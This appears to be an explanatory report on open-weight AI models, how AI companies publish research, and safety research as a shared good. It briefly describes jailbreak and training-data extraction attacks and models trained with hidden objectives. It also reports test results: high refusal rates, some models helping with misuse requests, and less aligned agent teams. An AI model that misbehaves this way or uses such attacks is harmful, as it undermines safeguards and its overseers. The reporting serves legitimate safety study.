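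Whatever the reason, people cannot examine the training data behind a growing share of the open models they download. Longpre and colleagues report that 2025 was the first year in which downloads of models that were only open-weight overtook those of open-source models. They classify a model as open-source solely by whether its training data is disclosed. The Open Source Initiative also requires complete code and a free licence, so the open-source share under its definition must be lower still.

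Downloads are a rough measure of use. One popular program for running models downloads an old Meta model whenever its developers run automatic tests, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. But a company can also download a model once and serve it to a million customers. To reduce the overcounting of old models, the researchers ran some analyses only on downloads from each model's first year. The typical downloaded model is also far smaller than the leading ones. In 2025 the median had 406 million weights, while Kimi K3 has nearly 7,000 times as many. So the study describes open models in general, not the few that compete with the best closed ones.

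### How far open-weight models lag

If open-weight models were as good as closed ones, it would matter less that some companies keep theirs closed. In March 2026, Stanford HAI put the best closed model about 3 percent ahead of the best open-weight one. Later estimates put open-weight models about four months behind. The two claims are compatible, though they sound quite different.

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 1,454. The report gives this 49-point gap as both 3.3 and 3.4 percent, the results of dividing it by the higher and the lower rating.

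Neither percentage means very much, because the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. The number of points is more useful. Under the standard chess formula, a player who is *d* points ahead should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the games:

| Date | Closed model's lead | Expected share of votes for the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 174 points | 73% |
| August 2024 | 7 points | 51% |
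| March 2026 | 49 points | 57% |

Open-weight models had almost caught up by the summer of 2024 and then fell further behind again, but voters still preferred the open model's answer more than 40% of the time. Arena is also an imperfect test, because voters may not notice errors in a difficult answer, and Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that companies can raise their ratings by adapting models to the site.

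Epoch AI measures the gap in time instead. It combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares the best open-weight models' scores with those that closed models had reached earlier. It found that the open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also described the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

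A small difference in quality can thus amount to a lag of several months, because the frontier moves slowly but continuously. The difference in quality matters to a customer choosing a model today, while the lag matters more to a researcher who needs weights to study a new ability, or to a government preparing for the day when anyone can download a model that has it.

Mozilla used a different method and found a similar lag of 4.4 months. Its data came from METR, a non-profit that measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The best closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones did, which is 0.8 of a doubling. Closed models had been doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so they would have passed the open models' current level 4.4 months earlier (0.8 × 5.5).

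Open models had been doubling theirs every 3.9 months. At that pace, they would reach the closed models' current level in 3.1 months. Estimates of the lag can therefore differ by more than a month, depending on whether "lag" means the time since closed models were at the open models' current level or the time open models will need to reach the closed models' current level. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But by Epoch AI's measure the gap had recently widened slightly, and a single release can change trends fitted to a small number of models.

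The gap also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 the following month, and by September Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the best closed one. The release of a single model, open or closed, can change the gap by more than its average change over a year.

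The lag also varies by task. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. It came first in a website-building contest. But it was 92 points behind Fable 5 on professional tasks graded by experts, which means losing about 63 percent of comparisons under the chess rating formula. Most of these results come from the companies that sell the models.

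The lag is longer in some areas, including hacking, which matters for safety. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months as of October 2026, and the lag on a test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs at about seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months for hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). People worried about misuse may welcome a longer lag because it gives defenders more time with the strongest models before attackers can download similar ones.

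All these estimates leave out models that a company uses only in-house. If the best closed model is one of these, the true lag is longer than outsiders can measure. When an open-weight model does catch up, it usually comes from a different developer. It can replace the closed model for many purposes, but its weights do not show what data the closed model's developer trained on or how that developer tested the model.

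### Which models people use

By one measure, open-weight models are already ahead. OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models from one account, publishes figures on which models they choose. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter had open weights, seven of them Chinese, according to Mozilla. That month DeepSeek also overtook Google, which had been first for 51 weeks, in the number of text requests.

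Whether open or closed models lead in usage depends on the measure. Business Standard (2026) reported that by June open models led on OpenRouter in tokens but not yet in requests. The two measures can differ because a chatbot may use a few hundred tokens to answer a question, while a coding agent can use a million on one job. Cheap models attract work that uses many tokens.

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, gives a very different picture. It estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88 percent of US companies' use of language models through APIs. The remaining 12 percent included other companies' closed models. The OpenRouter figures are more recent, but that explains only part of the difference, because open-weight models already accounted for nearly a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025.

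The rest comes from who is in each sample, and neither source is a good guide to the whole market. A large American company usually buys directly from a model's developer or through its cloud provider, under a contract that covers security and support, and this traffic never passes through OpenRouter. The programmers who use OpenRouter want to compare models and switch easily, and many of them care a great deal about price. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter's figures but decided against using them, partly because the figures are skewed towards models that have no API elsewhere. Menlo's estimate covers only American companies, which may avoid Chinese models, and Menlo profits if Anthropic looks successful.

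Closed models look more dominant by revenue than by usage. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue in which closed models had 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue. If open models had the rest, closed models earned almost five times as much per unit of use, which is about what one would expect from the price differences. Open Source For You's *Mozilla Challenges Monopolies With Inaugural State of Open Source AI Report* (2026) puts open models' share of worldwide AI revenue at a similar 4 percent. Revenue figures also exclude use by companies that download a model and run it on their own machines, since they pay the developer nothing.

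Surveys can reach those companies. The research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers for Mozilla in May 2026, according to Carey (2026) in *Mozilla Report*. In Mozilla's published figures, 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, so half used both. But open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production, that is, to be used in a finished product. The survey counted a developer who experiments with a small model at home the same as one who runs a large service, so it doesn't measure market share either.

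None of these sources covers the many people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. Only the companies that run those products know how much people use each model, and Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they scored had published detailed usage figures for its main model.

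## Whether company research is still published

Publishing a paper and releasing a model are separate decisions. Google described the Transformer design in a 2017 paper, while Meta released Llama 4's weights without a long technical report. Because a good paper teaches other researchers how to do something themselves, it can help them more than a finished model would, and publishing it can do more harm to the company's business.

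The number of papers a company publishes is a poor measure of how much it shares. A method that makes frontier training 20 percent cheaper might save a competitor tens of millions of dollars, but it counts as one paper, the same as a new way to sort satellite photographs that might save the competitor nothing. A company could stop publishing anything about how it trains language models and still publish more papers than before by hiring more people to work on weather forecasting and biology.

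### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In February 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Google told its AI researchers to hold off on sharing their work, according to a Washington Post report discussed on Slashdot (2023). That April it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind.

In April 2025 seven current and former research scientists at Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that vetting of papers had become tougher and more bureaucratic, according to Slashdot's summary, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). "Strategic" papers about generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to share work that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini, Google's family of language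 models, look bad beside others. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

A six-month embargo is longer than the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, so other companies may have matched the model that used the method by the time the embargo ends. But a fixed delay is hard to detect from the number of papers published each year. It lowers the total in the year it begins, and after that, papers held over from the previous year replace those held over to the next.

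joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, another summary of the report, describes two of the papers that never came out, one that compared Gemini unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4 and one about weaknesses in ChatGPT. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind blocked some work on other companies' flaws to avoid appearing "hostile". DeepMind replied that it does publish such work, under a responsible-disclosure policy.

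DeepMind researchers had published such a paper in November 2023. With colleagues at several universities, and after giving OpenAI 90 days' warning, they showed that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reproduce passages from its training data. So DeepMind did not block everything critical of ChatGPT, but this does not settle whether it blocked the disputed paper, or why. Withholding the comparison with GPT-4 is harder to defend. Test results reveal no method and expose no one to attack, so withholding them mainly protects Google's reputation and deprives customers of information they could use to choose between the two models.

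Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, left DeepMind for Anthropic a month before the Financial Times report. Carlini (2025) wrote in *Career Update* that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had managed it only by pushing them through regardless of the rules. He added that outsiders might think he had been "publishing just fine", since his list of publications did not show these obstacles.

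Carlini had an incentive to speak well of his new employer, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. But DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, according to ITdaily, while maintaining that it still shared a lot of research. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, has since quoted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying that commercial pressure means some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. There is little doubt that DeepMind tightened its rules, but nobody outside the company knows how many papers this stopped.

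Staff at the leading laboratories told Albergotti that people change jobs so often the research might as well be public. That may be true for companies that can afford to hire those people, but a university group or a small company abroad learns nothing when a researcher moves from Google to OpenAI.

Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute in September 2026. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum for their own and outside researchers that aims to make academic work accessible to the public. The institute may help people understand what DeepMind publishes, but that would not mean DeepMind is publishing more.

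Two months later, employees challenged contract clauses that restrict criticism of the company for life. Google responded that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed new employees' contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) also covers the dispute. The clauses concern what people may say rather than which papers they may publish, but they matter here because most of what the public knows about DeepMind's publication rules came from people who worked there.

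### Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

Other companies had also become more secretive about their research. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in early 2024 that leading AI companies were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Many of these employees had left universities partly because they were promised they could keep publishing.

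Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory, FAIR, kept publishing openly for longer. In autumn 2025, Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that its papers would need an additional review. Yann LeCun, who founded the laboratory, considered stepping down that September, partly over the new rules and partly because Meta had chosen somebody else as chief scientist of its new AI division, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. A Meta spokesperson replied, in a statement carried in heise online's *FAIR*, that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". Both accounts could be accurate, because a review can delay a paper, or lead researchers to leave out the useful part, without preventing publication.

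John Ioannidis, a Stanford scientist who studies how research works, and his team made a rough count of publications from all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, that existed between 1998 and 2025. They included journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints (papers posted before peer review), but only those with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, and found 2,077. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) reports that more than half the companies had none. OpenAI's publications received nearly 40 percent of all the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers.

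Unicorns together accounted for one in every thousand AI papers in 2025, according to the news report quoted on Roughly Daily. OpenAI alone built a fifth of the models on Stanford's list of notable ones that year. The comparison is a little unfair because the first figure comes from a study by Ioannidis's team, which did not count the blog posts and technical reports that companies like OpenAI usually use to announce their work. Some of these contain real science, while others, like the GPT-4 report, leave out the method. The study also excludes Google and Meta because they are not private companies.

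According to Carlini, Anthropic publishes safety research but not how it trains its models or designs its products. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish about their models, because of worries about trade secrets (covered in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

### Company-funded papers

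If companies are publishing less, their share of papers at the main AI conferences should fall. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and co-authors, 2025) measured that share through funding. The researchers used a bibliographic database to identify the funders acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences. They sorted the larger funders by hand into companies and others, then used software to match the names of smaller ones.

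Company-funded papers rose from 4 percent of the total in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then slipped to 9 percent in 2022. Their influence also grew during this period. Gnewuch and Ruas divided the citations these papers received from other AI papers by the number expected from their share of all papers. By 2021 this ratio had passed 1, so company-funded papers were cited more than expected.

Company-funded papers have a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for those with no funding. These medians give a fairer comparison than the study's high-impact group, which includes 12 percent of company-funded papers and 4 percent of those with public or non-profit funding. Those percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each, so a company-funded paper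 needed 570 citations to qualify. A paper with public or non-profit funding needed 893, because that group is larger and has a higher h-index.

Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies are moving to their own channels, as OpenAI did when it put the GPT-4 report on its website. That is plausible, but their data can't confirm it. Acknowledgements give only a lower bound on company funding, since a paper written entirely by Google's staff may not thank Google for money. The database also lacked NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Most importantly, the data end in 2022, before Google's order to hold off sharing research, so they don't cover its effects. However, Ilan Strauss and colleagues found that the number of company papers fell from 2023 to 2024.

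### More openness at conferences

A later study seems to point the other way. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) examined all 56,800 papers that five leading conferences, including NeurIPS, published from 2014 to 2024. They had a language model read each paper and answer seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether it linked to its code, used a public dataset and described the hardware. They developed the questions on 400 papers that people had already assessed, and checked 160 of the results by hand.

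Among papers that reported experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11 to 64 percent. The share with neither fell from 29 to 4 percent. Coakley and colleagues then estimated how many papers other scientists could reproduce. An earlier study had managed to reproduce 86 percent of papers with open code and data, and 33 percent of those with open data alone. In 2024, these two groups made up 64 and 27 percent of papers, which gives:

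0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

The same calculation gives 28 percent for 2014. It assumes that no paper without open data is reproducible, which may be too harsh. A bigger weakness is that the 86 percent comes from six successes in seven attempts. If one more had failed, the estimate for 2024 would be about 55 percent. The growth in shared code is much better established than the growth in reproducibility, although the language model checked only whether a paper gave a link, not whether the code was complete or still available.

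Companies took part in this change. Until 2017, papers by academics alone usually documented their experiments better than papers with at least one company author. From 2018 onwards, papers with a company author usually did better, though Coakley and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference over the whole period. The share of papers with a company author fell from its peak between 2018 and 2021, which agrees with the funding study despite the different measure. But companies may not have published fewer papers, because the five conferences together grew tenfold in a decade.

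Coakley and colleagues suggest that the company papers still reaching conferences may be essentially academic research, and that companies share code and data once these no longer give them a competitive advantage. If so, the papers look more open partly because companies no longer publish the work they want to keep secret.

### Counting what companies do not submit

A made-up company can show how all these findings fit together. In the table, "valuable" projects are those whose methods would help a competitor.

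| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable projects finished | 20 | 60 |
| Valuable projects published | 15 | 5 |
| Other projects finished | 80 | 140 |
| Other projects published | 65 | 115 |
| Company's papers in total | 80 | 120 |
| Its papers with open code | 32 (40%) | 84 (70%) |
| Its share of all conference papers | 10% of 800 | 8% of 1,500 |

The company goes from publishing three in four of its valuable methods to one in twelve. Over the same period it publishes 50% more papers and shares code far more often, and its share of the conference falls only slightly. Outsiders can see only the last three rows. Citations would not reveal the change either, because researchers can cite only what a company publishes, and they may well cite its remaining papers more than most.

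The missing papers are unlikely to be a random selection. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) describes one likely bias, in which researchers readily publish attacks on deployed models while companies have little reason to describe their defences in similar detail. The literature could then make models seem less well defended than they are. Bias can also favour companies, as when DeepMind reportedly withheld the unfavourable comparison with GPT-4. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) compares such selection to the tobacco industry's publications, which were much more favourable than independent research, and warns that selective publication is very hard to detect without internal records.

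Medicine has a partial solution. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol patients, so anyone can look for registered trials that never led to a paper. AI research is harder to register because a project may have no clear starting point, and competitors could learn what to try from its title alone.

An auditor with access to company records could publish, for each year and broad subject, how many papers researchers asked to publish, how many the company approved, delayed or refused, how long the delays lasted and what reasons it gave. If refusals rose for papers on training language models but not for papers on biology, commercial secrecy would be the likely explanation. The auditor would also need to know how many people worked on each subject, since researchers who expect a refusal may never write the paper.

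Outsiders could already do some of this. They could add technical reports and blog posts to the count and score each one for how much of the method it explains, which would show whether companies have merely changed where they publish. They could also compare individual researchers' publications before and after a company changes its rules. To detect embargoes, they could check how old the models tested in each paper are. If DeepMind's papers increasingly report experiments on models that are six months old, the delay is probably real.

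## Safety research as a shared good

A company that keeps a safety method to itself can leave its competitors' users exposed to harm. Many people therefore argue that safety research is a public good. Developers build their leading models in similar ways, so a method that prevents harm from one model should help with the others. Nelson's argument about basic research then applies to safety too, and companies will turn down some worthwhile research because much of the benefit would go to others. They also have little reason to share what they find.

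### Five companies and one finding

Suppose a safety finding would cost $10 million to produce and be worth $6 million to each of five companies. It would be worth $30 million to them in total, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $4 million, so none would. Two companies could split the cost and each come out $1 million ahead. The other three would then get the finding for free and gain $6 million each, so every company has a reason to wait for others to make the deal. If all five split the cost equally, each would pay $2 million and come out $4 million ahead.

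A company can also lose business by helping its competitors. Suppose customers prefer safer models, so that a company with the finding wins $2 million of business from each competitor without it. Being the only company with the finding is now worth $14 million (6 + 4 × 2), more than the $10 million it costs. But the company won't publish, since it would lose the extra $8 million and be left with a benefit of only $6 million. Each competitor also does better by paying for the finding itself, whatever the others do, so all five end up with it and none wins business from the others.

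| What the companies do | Total spending | Total safety value | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One pays and keeps the finding secret | $10 million | $6 million | $4 million loss |
| All five pay separately and keep it secret | $50 million | $30 million | $20 million loss |
| They pay for it once and share it | $10 million | $30 million | $20 million gain |

Competition on safety can thus get research funded, but it can also make companies more secretive and lead them to repeat each other's work. Some of that repetition can be useful, because five teams may notice different things. The table also leaves out the benefit to public safety, which could make even the third row worthwhile.

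Suppose a safety finding costs *c* and is worth *v* to each of *n* companies, and a company that has it wins business worth *b* from each competitor that doesn't. A company will pay for the finding alone if *v* + (*n* − 1)*b* is greater than *c*, while the companies together gain from one shared finding if *nv* is greater than *c*. Once a company has the finding, it will publish only if the rewards of publishing exceed (*n* − 1)*b*, the business it would give up. Those rewards might include a better reputation, easier hiring, or less risk that a competitor's accident brings strict regulation on the whole industry.

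### Which safety work fits the argument

A lot of safety research, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, pays for itself. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) explains that such research can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its models more useful. Work on robustness, which means behaving acceptably on unusual or hostile inputs, could let companies sell AI for surgery or driving, where customers can't accept rare failures. The public-good argument gives little reason to worry that companies will neglect such work, though they may keep the results to themselves.

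Other findings are of little use to competitors because they concern one model, and another may not have the same weaknesses. When OpenAI tested its own and Anthropic's models in 2025, it used some conversations that its testers had devised to find weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. Anthropic's models did very well on these, which OpenAI (2025) had expected for that reason. But in April 2024 Anthropic published an attack called many-shot jailbreaking, which it found effective on most large language models. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.) This kind of finding is much closer to the one in the worked example.

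Delaney and colleagues expect companies to hold back robustness research in particular, because publishing it can show attackers which defences to defeat. They see much less danger in publishing interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. A finding too dangerous to publish can still be valuable to four competitors.

Nicholas Carlini argued for openness when he moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025. As he understood Anthropic's position, which he shared, safety "shouldn't be a competitive advantage", because everyone needs to be safe and nobody yet knows how. He thought the field needed so much progress, so quickly, that no single organisation could work everything out, so he wanted research on security and on flaws in machine learning to be open by default. He did not think that everyone who puts known good practice into a product should be publishing.

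In the terms of the example, Carlini wants companies to act as if *b* were zero. His reasons explain why the public would benefit, but they don't give a company a commercial motive. He was aware of this, and pointed out that because a company has no wants of its own, its behavior depends on what the people in it want and what its procedures make easy. Researchers who can easily find another job have some power to insist on publishing. Carlini admitted that he had received special treatment and did not know whether others could get the same assurances.

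### Eighty safety papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues examined what Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They searched the companies' websites, and searched a preprint archive for papers whose first author worked at one of the companies. They found 80 papers, read the titles and abstracts, and put each paper in the category that fitted it best.

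| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design, such as systems with formal proofs of safety | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning, or removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
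| Model organisms, or models deliberately made to misbehave so that researchers can study them | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety, or risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Control, or preventing harm from a model that may be working against its developer | 0 | 0% |

The top four subjects account for 69 of the 80 papers. Three of these subjects fit the commercial explanation well. Interpretability fits less well because customers rarely notice it. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain its interest better than its incentives do.

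Commercial incentives may also discourage some research. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model might alarm the public or prompt new regulation. If one of its products later causes harm, the research could be used as evidence that the company knew of the danger, making a court more likely to find it negligent. When agents from two companies interact badly, it may be unclear which company is to blame, so neither has much reason to study the problem. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would continue to neglect model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design unless governments, philanthropists or universities intervened.

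The study counts only published papers, so it cannot show how much work the companies kept to themselves. It also missed some relevant papers, such as DeepMind's on cooperation between AI agents, which did not meet the search criteria. The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety therefore does not mean that nobody at the three companies was working on it.

These figures are now out of date, and companies have since published work in several of the gaps. The largest change is in model organisms. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked teams who did not know the goal to investigate. Later posts on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* include a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, several studies of control, new ways to confine or remove dangerous knowledge, and tests of lie detection.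 In April 2026, Anthropic reported that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

The prediction about model organisms has therefore been wrong for at least one company, although Delaney and colleagues allowed that Anthropic might continue such work against its incentives. The gap in multi-agent safety is only partly filled, because agents working together towards one goal are a simpler case than agents from different companies with different goals. Nothing on Anthropic's list up to July 2026 looks like a serious attempt at safety by design, the kind of long-term, commercially unrewarding research that Nelson expected companies to underfund.

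### Research on harms after release

Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out harms from models already in use, but *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) included them. The study collected 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A language model helped classify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

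Most of the comparisons divide the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. A paper with two OpenAI researchers among its four authors counts as half a paper for OpenAI, with half the citations. Counted this way, the companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI of all kinds, with an average of 78 citations each, and the universities produced 3,578, with an average of 22. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. The universities compared much better by number of papers, and Google DeepMind was the only company that stood out.

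Citations measure influence rather than quality, and a company with a famous model will attract attention whatever it publishes. But Strauss and colleagues probably understate the companies' influence. OpenAI has fewer than 18,000 citations in their data, which omit its main paper on training models to follow instructions, with about 13,000 citations.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas where deployed AI could do serious harm or expose companies to lawsuits. Among all papers on generative AI, not just safety papers, these areas accounted for only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities'. Both figures are probably too low, because the search relied on a few keywords. A paper on medical diagnosis, for instance, counted as medical only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "hospital", "clinician"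 or "health insurance".

The small gap between 4 and 6 percent hides larger differences between subjects. Dividing the number of papers in an area by each group's total gives the following rates for four of the eight:

| Area | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
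| Medical settings | 6 | 15 |
| Persuasion, addiction, flattery and reward hacking | 4 | 4 |

Companies wrote about accuracy, which customers will pay for, at twice the rate of universities. They wrote about misinformation at about a third of the universities' rate, and much of its harm falls on people who are not their customers. This fits the public-good argument, although some company counts are as low as eight papers.

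Commercial incentives cannot explain the last row, however, since universities neglected persuasion and addiction just as much. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction to AI systems or relationships with them. They blame both commercial motives and a focus on catastrophic risks. Lack of data is another likely cause, because companies hold the records of how people use their models and outsiders see only fragments. If so, more grants to universities would not fill the gap on their own. Companies may have changed course since the period the study covers. Shortly before that period ended, in February 2025, Anthropic announced a research team for risks after deployment.

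### Joint tests, released tools and joint papers

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a direct form of sharing in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards so that they would not interfere with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested four models that OpenAI was then using in ChatGPT. Both companies published their results in August.

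Each company's models had strengths and weaknesses. Claude models followed their developer's instructions at least as well as OpenAI's when a user tried to override them, but were generally worse at resisting jailbreaks. Without web browsing, they refused to answer up to 70 percent of questions designed to produce invented facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, it found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

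The exercise also exposed mistakes by OpenAI's automatic grader. Once OpenAI accounted for them, Claude matched o3 on one set of jailbreaks. A company that tests only its own models may have less reason to look for such mistakes, especially when they make its models look good.

But the companies shared only a little. All the models were already public, so neither company could check a model while there was still time to delay its release. OpenAI reached Anthropic's models through an ordinary public API and could not examine their weights. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5. The special access was also temporary, and Anthropic soon revoked it in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

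Released tools may do more good in the long run, because people can use them without the developer's cooperation. In October 2025 Anthropic published Petri, a program in which AI agents test how another model behaves in situations they invent. A second version, released in January 2026, added 70 new scenarios and better measures to keep models from detecting that they are being tested. Bloom, released in December 2025, generates tests for any behaviour a researcher wants to measure. The collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours lets people practise on cases where the right answer is known.

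Outsiders can run these tools on any model they can access, but the tools don't give them unreleased models or records of real use. Published test scenarios can also become less useful, since they may end up in the next model's training data. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Mozilla and others announced an Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open tools, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

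Researchers from competing companies also sometimes write papers together. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations urged developers to preserve their ability to monitor models' written reasoning. That October, Carlini and co-authors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere broke 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost every attack. Companies can share arguments and methods in such papers without revealing how they train or protect their own models. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers with authors from both companies and universities.

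### The Frontier Model Forum

Some findings are too sensitive for a public paper but would help competitors. The main private channel for sharing them is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about serious risks, including AI assistance with biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

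The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members may share: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that receives information may use it only for nine purposes related to safety and security, according to the Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. For example, it may use a competitor's jailbreaks to generate training examples that close a known safety gap, but not to improve its model in general. Safety improvements may be hard to separate from general ones in practice, because much safety research also makes models more useful.

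In February 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, flaws and improved safety procedures, and the May brief credited the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies. But neither document reveals how many findings each member contributed, how quickly others acted on them, or what members chose not to share. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* had described the details of the agreement's use as unclear, and the later updates only partly answer that criticism. The Forum has a good reason not to publish the jailbreaks themselves, but that reason does not apply to a count of them.

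In economic terms, the exchange is a club good. Limiting it to members makes companies more willing to share, since they know who will receive the information, but it also excludes people who could use that information. Just Security, a law and policy publication, points out that neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member. An attacker who finds that six companies have fixed a flaw can try a seventh. The Forum plans to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

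The Forum also helps pay for research, much like the companies in the worked example that split the cost. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) reports more than $10 million in research funding through its partnership with the AI Safety Fund, including support for a new test of models' knowledge of virology. That amount is small compared with the cost of a single frontier model. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, which anyone can read.

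The members also use the Forum for a more commercial purpose. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using it to share information about attempts to distil their models. A distilled copy may lack the original's safeguards, so sharing this information may help public safety. It certainly helps protect the companies' income, which may be why they were willing to cooperate.

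### Competition law

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, may discourage companies from cooperating on safety. It exists to stop competitors from making agreements that harm customers. Some agreements, such as fixing prices, are illegal whatever the justification. Courts judge most others by whether they help competition more than they harm it, so a good motive is not enough. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members had to avoid competing on price to keep their work safe.

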